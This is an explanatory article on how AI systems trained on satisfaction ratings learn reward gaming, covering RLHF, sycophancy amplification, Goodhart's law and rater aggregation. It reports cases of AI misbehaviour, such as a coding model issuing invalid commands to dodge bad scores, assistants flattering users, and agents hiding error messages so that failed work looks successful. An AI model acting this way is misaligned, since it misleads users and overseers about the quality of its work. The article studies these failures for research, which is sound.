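# Reward gaming when AI systems are optimised on user and stakeholder satisfaction ratings

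## How satisfaction ratings become a training target

Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents train them partly on what people think of their output. At first, paid workers supplied most of these judgements. Developers now also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users, star scores, and signs of approval such as a user coming back the next day. Any recorded judgement of this kind is a rating, and the person who makes it is a rater. Developers rely on ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But a rating is only a proxy for the answer's true value, meaning what the developer cares about, such as whether the answer was correct or did the user lasting good. A system trained to raise its ratings may learn to give better answers. It may also learn reward gaming, which is raising its ratings by flattering people, hiding its failures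 or exploiting the way the developer records the ratings.

### Ratings and raters

Professional annotators mostly make paired comparisons, marking which of two responses to a prompt is better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option from early work at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reduced each eight-point rating to a win or a loss before training. Lambert points out that the winning response may simply be the less incorrect of the two.

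Consumer products use lighter formats, such as a thumb up or down, a score out of five, an emoji, or a pick from several generated images. Some companies also infer satisfaction from what users do. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company, Chai Research, asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, but it also tracked how long each conversation lasted, whether the user pressed the button for a new reply, and whether the user was still using the app thirty days later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding tool Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied.

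Raters differ, as formats do. Annotators follow written instructions and often judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers to their own questions without instructions and have a stake in what they hear. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether people should rate replies to their own prompts at all, given the risk of sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for developers to want users' ratings anyway: the data cost nothing, satisfied users suit the company's commercial interest, and individual feedback allows a model to adapt to individual people.

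A business that deploys someone else's model also acts as a rater when it scores conversations by sales made or complaints closed. Some people have a stake in a response but can't rate it, such as a colleague whose conduct a user asks about or a tenant whose landlord asked for help with a letter. The ratings also leave out users who close the window without pressing anything.

### From ratings to a trained model

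The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. The model is called the policy when treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It produces several responses to each prompt, and raters compare them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records that preference, but not how much the correct name and the polite caveat each contributed to it.

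Developers next fit a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. The score therefore has no natural zero, and nobody can tell from comparisons alone that both responses were bad.

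Training then pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, within a limit. The developer maximises

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is the model before this stage, and KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from the reference's. Liu and colleagues explain the limit as a guard against a policy that drifts far from its starting point and exploits weaknesses in the reward model. The best solution has a simple form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/τ). With τ at 1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7. With τ at 0.25 the factor is about 55. So τ sets the optimisation pressure, and small flaws in the score matter far more when it is low. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the same solution to train the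 policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Best-of-N optimises for the reward model's score without changing the policy. The system draws N responses, scores them all with the reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Chai used its reward model this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.6 for four draws and about 6 for a thousand.

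A commercial system rarely depends on a single reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mix. After training, OpenAI also tests a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage before deciding whether to release it. Cursor turns user reactions into a new version of its model in about five hours.

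### Thumbs without a comparison

The Bradley-Terry formula requires two responses to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one response, so nobody knows how that user would have rated another.

One way round this is to fit a reward model that predicts the label directly. Chai's reward model estimated the probability that a response would count as engaging, given the conversation so far. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the policy on the labels themselves. It defines a response's implied reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference model. Training pushes this reward above a baseline for approved responses and below it for disapproved ones, where the baseline represents the policy's typical output. The push weakens when the reward is far from the baseline. On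 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, even when its training data were just existing pairs split into separate good and bad examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) discusses KTO alongside a later method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which uses the same implied reward to train the policy as a classifier that distinguishes thumbs-up from thumbs-down.

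Unpaired labels, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, work well enough as training data, but they are affected more than comparisons by things other than the quality of the answer. In a comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same request, so that person's mood and the difficulty of the request cancel out. A thumbs-down on "your warranty has expired" may express only annoyance about the warranty. Training on many such ratings gives a policy an incentive to avoid bad news, even when the news is well worded.

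### What counts as reward gaming

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, a term closely related to reward gaming. They define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and prove that, across all policies that can choose actions at random, this holds only in trivial cases. Almost any rating that differs from the true reward can therefore be gamed in principle, so the definition gives little help in deciding which ratings are worth using.

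In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead define reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's ordinary behaviour; otherwise, the proxy was never a sensible measure, and a bad result from optimising it is unsurprising. Hacking has occurred only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did.

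Reward gaming means getting higher ratings in ways that lower the true value or leave it unchanged. An assistant that gets more thumbs-up by adding a compliment to an otherwise unchanged answer has gamed its ratings, even though nobody is worse off. If it gets more thumbs-up because its answers have become more accurate, that is honest improvement. Both can happen in one training run, so a rising rating alone doesn't show whether the assistant has improved.

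Reward gaming also differs from plain error. A model that misquotes a delivery date because its data are outdated has made a mistake, and training does not reinforce such mistakes unless they earn better ratings. The model is gaming its ratings if customers reward early dates and the dates it quotes get earlier as training continues.

Gaming also doesn't require deceiving a rater. Cursor's system at first discarded every example in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never received a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

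A model can also game its ratings without intending to. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a model can develop a habit of flattery without having any representation of ratings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that does represent its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They add that one model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders on longer tasks. Evidence that a system games its ratings is therefore not enough to show that it intends to.

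### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for the noise in it | The top-rated reply out of a thousand owes part of its score to a rater in a good mood |
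| Extremal | Optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Raters preferred friendly replies to curt ones, so training arrives at gushing replies unlike any they had rated |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Careful answers tend to be long and to rate well, so the policy pads its answers |
| Adversarial | Another party with goals of its own exploits the measure | A seller's staff pose as customers and press thumbs-down whenever the assistant recommends a rival |

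The regressional form is unavoidable and fairly mild. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true value. The score overstates the response's quality, but choosing the higher-scoring response is still right. Fatter tails change this. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form.

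The boundary between the causal and adversarial forms is less clear than it looks in the table. Manheim and Garrabrant count a case as adversarial when a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a measure and the agent does so in a way the regulator had not considered. A policy trained on ratings fits that description fairly well, so the padded answers could go in either row.

### Four gaps between a rating and true value

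Goodhart's law applies only when a measure differs from the goal it stands for. Satisfaction ratings differ from their goal in at least four ways, all of which can be shown in an invented example. Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support assistant, asks customers for a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of each chat, and retrains the assistant on the results every week.

A customer writes that his wardrobe door is defective, but his photo shows that he has fitted the hinge upside down. Some customers would welcome the correction, but he is sure of himself and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with him and orders a new door, which will not close either. This is an example of biased taste, people's tendency to rate validation above accuracy, especially when the question is their own. Williams and colleagues call users gameable if an AI system can use harmful means to get positive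 feedback from them.

The second gap is the short horizon. If users always rate the assistant before they see the outcome, a broken promise doesn't lower the rating. For example, the assistant tells another customer that her refund will arrive within three days, and she presses thumbs-up. The refund takes three weeks, and by then the chat has closed and her rating is in the training data.

The assistant books collections by sending commands to the shop's delivery system, and one of these commands fails. The customer cannot see the command or the error message, so they cannot tell whether "your collection is booked" is true. This is called partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models it with an agent that installs software while a human judges its work from a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without errors could follow either a success or a hidden failure,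 and the human's judgement depends on how likely they think concealment is. Annotators with access to the delivery system would catch the false booking, but they still could not see what would happen three weeks later.

The last gap comes from merging different people's views. Suppose 70% of customers whose table arrives scratched prefer a voucher and 30% want a repair. Liu and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences, so the reward model scores the voucher about 0.85 points higher than the repair. If the assistant used to offer the two equally often, training with τ at 0.25 makes it offer the voucher about 97% of the time. The minority almost loses the option it wanted, even though no rater was mistaken or misled. With more than two options, a single score fitted to raters with different preferences can behave like a Borda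 count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how it fares on average against the others. The ratings also leave out the shop, which pays for the vouchers, and the driver delivering a second door, because neither can rate these chats.

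## Theory: why maximising ratings distorts behaviour

Optimising an AI system on ratings can make its bias much larger than the bias in the ratings, so raters with a slight taste for flattery can produce a very flattering assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They apply their result to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but it holds for any measurable behaviour in a response.

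### When training amplifies a behaviour

The derivation starts from the rule that training multiplies a response's old probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its score. Write β for 1/τ, so that a higher β means more optimisation pressure, and call the reference model the base policy. Dividing by Z, the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now let g(y) measure some behaviour of a response y, for example 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The average of g under the trained policy is the base policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own average of g leaves

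change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(βr) among the base policy's responses. A behaviour that tends to appear in high-scoring responses therefore becomes more common even if it did not cause the high scores.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The base policy agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user, and an agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than a correction. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(β). Agreement rises to about 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2, and 93% at β = 4. The raters need not be extreme to produce a one-unit gap, which means they prefer the agreeing answer in only 73% of comparisons.

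For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge largely escapes the effect. That holds only at moderate pressure. With the same one-unit gap, a policy that agrees 1% of the time reaches 2.7% at β = 1 but 36% at β = 4.

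When β is small, exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so the condition for agreement to grow is roughly that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. This mean-gap condition is easy to check, but it can give the wrong prediction under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 10%, which are unusually well explained, score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 20% to 23%. At β = 2 it falls to 4%, because the few excellent corrections now carry most of the weight. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

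Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If U(y) is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y, then

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Selection depends only on how the responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are. In the muscle example, the selected answer agrees with the user whenever at least one of the N drafts does, so it agrees 59% of the time with four drafts and 97% with sixteen. If the answers differed in no other way, a score lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 1.

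### How raters' bias enters the reward

Developers start with comparisons, so they need to know which comparisons produce a reward gap. Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can do so. Shapira and colleagues summarise these in a bias statistic,

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer and the average runs over mixed pairs from the base policy. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap. A positive B then predicts that mild optimisation will increase sycophancy.

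How often agreement wins is not a safe substitute for B. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers win 70% of their comparisons, while the other 20% endorse something so absurd that they win only 2%. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.1 because the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Training on these ratings would at first reduce agreement.

Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the paper also includes a version with a margin for error. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The mean gap is certain to be positive if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, this threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. The prediction can fail when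 B is below the threshold. In one constructed case with four possible responses, B is 0.32 and the fitted reward still slightly favours correction.

B can be positive even when raters don't lean to one side of a debate, because they may favour whichever answer supports the user. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side can therefore still teach a model to agree with all of them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this bias arises because supportive answers feel kinder and because some raters share the user's mistake. They conjecture that shared mistakes make the bias worse when users rate answers to their own questions.

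### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

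or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example m₁/m₀ is exp(β), so the penalty is one unit at every β, and it brings agreement back to 20%. The relative odds among the correcting answers stay as ordinary training left them, and so do those among the agreeing answers. Training can therefore still favour the clearer of two corrections.

The penalty only stops agreement from growing, so the base policy's original 20% remains. It also requires a way to detect agreement, including subtle agreement through framing or omission, and a policy under optimisation pressure may learn to evade detection. The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so those cases must be identified during training, or the model will lose reward for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it.

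### A test on public reward models

To measure how often the reward gap described in the theory occurs in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added either a mistaken hint ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

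The researchers next had a second model answer the prompts without special instructions and applied best-of-N. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of its size. On most prompts the reward models scored correction higher, so they had no general preference for agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions and may differ in tone or length, which the researchers did not control for. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no false belief to correct. The best-of-N test used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the answers, so it mainly shows that the gap carries over from scripted answers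 to ordinary ones. Commercial reward models are often much larger than these three. The formulas also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the 40% and 65% figures are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

### What the rating leaves out

An agreement penalty addresses a problem the developer has already noticed, but other drawbacks of a response may never affect its rating. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

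Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the service starts with 2 units of each rewarded attribute and about 6.8 of each of the other two, for a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards the rewarded pair at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. But the system's own score is still rising, so it continues. It ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality, no diversity and no well-being. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Giving the two neglected attributes a tenth of the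 weight of the others would raise the final total only to 15.5.

As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can trade some of it for a little more of a rewarded one, so if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. With two more assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually drives total value below any given level. The first is that pushing the world very far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when returns diminish. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The loss is limited if the omitted attributes have a high minimum, and the system gains nothing by reducing them if they do not compete with the rewarded ones for resources.

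The paper describes two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that gains on its objective are real gains, but this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always covers what matters most in the current situation. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. If it may waste them, the worst case is so bad that the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Retraining the furniture shop's assistant every week does not revise the objective in this sense, because each week's ratings omit the same costs.

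Economists had studied this trade-off in employment thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is performance pay for teachers, which critics feared would lead them to drill the basic skills in standardised tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In an extreme case from 1989, a teacher in South Carolina passed her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

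When the employer can measure the first of two tasks but not the second, the best bonus for the first is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much the cost of effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly effort on the second task becomes more costly. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, so the bonus should be smaller than the first task alone would justify, and perhaps zero. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should offer a larger bonus.

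Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. If the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even for a contractor who does not mind risk, because any bonus for speed would draw all the attention away from the unmeasured work. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A language model that already gives useful answers before training on ratings is in a comparable position, and leaving the rating out of its training would be the closest equivalent to paying a fixed sum.

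### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true value plus an error. It shows that the KL limit can fail to stop a system from exploiting the error if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose the chance that a response's score exceeds its true value by more than x points is 1/x³. The base policy then produces an error above 10,000 points about once in a trillion responses. Imagine a new policy that produces such responses once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02, because KL divergence weights each change by how often the new policy produces the response. If scores were normally distributed with variance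 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 points. By concentrating on even rarer errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while the true value stays about the same. A spot check of a hundred conversations would probably find none of these errors.

The result changes if the error has light tails and is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty then raises true value without bound, provided true value has no upper limit. Without independence, light tails are not enough, even if the error averages zero. For example, if the score is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre responses with large upward errors. Selecting for high scores will then eventually leave average quality no better than before.

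The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice, including the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings of text was ambiguous. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03 points. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so these models do not appear to have the problem, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

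Even with heavy tails, the failure is possible but not certain. The policies in the proof are one of many families that score well, and actual training may find others. An upper limit on the score rules the failure out. A model that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up has this limit built in, but a Bradley-Terry score does not. Capping a score can create a new error where extreme outcomes matter, such as when a share-trading agent's capped reward is the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

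If reward models have light-tailed errors, true quality should keep rising under optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are related to true quality, since the features that earn a response undeserved points may also make it worse.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Under partial observability, even a reward model that predicts ratings perfectly can mislead. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then finds the policy that maximises how good the work looks, J_obs, when the developer wanted to maximise how good it is, J. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

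J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better to raters than the truly best policy but is worse. Compared with the best policy, its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either raters overestimate the work more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less because the policy gives up real value to prevent underestimation, which the paper calls overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step. The theorem states that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same state of the world always produces the same observation.

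Which of them occurs depends on how suspicious the raters are. In the example of the software-installing agent, suppose an open failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because the user has to discover the fault later. A rater who sees no message assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the agent never tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values silence at −6p, so hiding the error earns a higher rating than reporting it when p is below five-sixths.

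More suspicious raters would remove this incentive, but they can create another. In the paper's second example, a successful installation also prints no message by default. Raters who suspect that a silent agent did nothing will push it towards printing long logs that they would rather not read.

Both problems disappear if raters see everything, because unlimited comparisons then determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. They also disappear if raters know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly from that knowledge, which no real rater can do.

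A more practical approach is to model what raters believe when they see a given log and account for those beliefs when learning from their ratings. In small simulations, the researchers tried this on four cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to guarantee it. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed its error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. When the ratings do contain enough information, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what they value.

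### Raters whose preferences change

The results above treat the rater's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, and they let the system's actions change that state.

In their main example, Bob does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one at −100. But it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100, so his ratings add up to +100 after three steps. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although he objected at the start.

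Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change. The result requires that the system can change the person and that its objective counts ratings from after the change. If the same policy is best under every reward function a person could have, nobody needs to decide which function should count.

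A shorter horizon protects Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now and loses trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Relying on the person's original preferences has a different drawback. A therapy chatbot that learned what a client wanted on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

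| Objective | Whose view counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end, judging everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock early preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
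| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, with no planning ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set of preferences treated as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every person the user could become | May permit only doing nothing |

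They consider RLHF for language models closest to the final or the myopic objective, since raters judge a response after reading it. Flattery or an air of authority in a response can therefore sway the rater as they read and raise the rating, without any long-term plan. Under the final objective, converting Bob is the best choice even with a one-step horizon.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that one cannot tell from the mathematics alone which influence is harmful. Suppose the recommender offers Bob piano practice, which he dislikes until he becomes good at it. The numbers could be the same as in a case of harmful influence, but many people would want the system to keep recommending it.

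## Theory: combining raters who disagree or rate strategically

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when its raters want different things. Suppose people ask an assistant to summarise a rental contract. It can write a short summary (A), a summary that cites the relevant clauses (B) or a clause-by-clause commentary (C). Sixty per cent of the raters want brevity and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% want to check the details and rank them B, C, A. No rater is mistaken, but training has to favour one response over the others.

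### How one score settles a disagreement

The Borda count gives a response two points for each rater who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it third. A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The points a rater gives a response equal the number of rivals they rank below it. Since each response has two rivals, half its average is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival, which is 70% for B and 60% for A.

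Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks responses in this order when the ratings depend on hidden context. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses in Borda order, which is the order of their actual win rates against the sampled responses. When the model fits the data as well as it can, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores follow the order of the actual win rates. The proof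 assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can vary freely.

In the contract example, the best fit puts B about 0.3 points above A and C about 1.2 points below A. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If a policy starts by offering the three equally often, training with τ at 0.25 makes it offer B 77% of the time, A 23% of the time, and C almost never.

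B may still be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours such compromises, and that critics object to this because it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### How sampling and dishonesty change the winner

B's win is harder to defend once C is removed, because A then beats B by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind about either. When raters compare responses drawn at random from a model, B outscores A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. With five drafts of A, four of B and one of C, A wins, but adding three paraphrases of C makes B win.

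Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, so that ten paraphrases count for little more than one. Someone must still decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

Retraining can also reverse the result. The policy that now offers B 77% of the time hardly ever produces C, so if the developer collects new ratings on that policy's own responses, A outscores B. The change in policy has changed the training target, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

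Raters can also change the target by lying. If the 60% claim to rank the responses A, C, B, then A scores 1.2, C 1.0 and B 0.8, and A wins. This works as long as just over a third of that group lies. The other 40% can retaliate by claiming to rank them C, B, A. C then wins with 1.4, although every rater prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that social choice theorists, who study methods of collective decision-making, have long known that the Borda count rewards misreporting.

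Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both rivals, so it wins with or without C, but it is the last choice of 40% of raters. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows more generally that different training losses implement different voting rules, so a developer who picks a loss for technical convenience also picks how to settle disagreements.

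### Strength of preference

Comparisons show which response a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 0.2 from response X and none from Y, while the other 40% get a benefit of 1 from Y and none from X. If everyone picks the response they prefer, X wins 60% of comparisons, but its average benefit across all users is 0.12, compared with 0.40 for Y.

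Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less. That saves the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

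Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. They also prove that standard training does rank them correctly when the differences between raters are random and follow the same distribution for every response. The problem therefore arises mainly when some responses matter far more than others to particular people. They also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

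### Distributional preference learning

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a reward model that outputs a range of possible values for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. A wide spread warns the developer that raters may be judging a response by different standards. The developer can then train on a low quantile of the range, which penalises responses that some raters would judge very badly.

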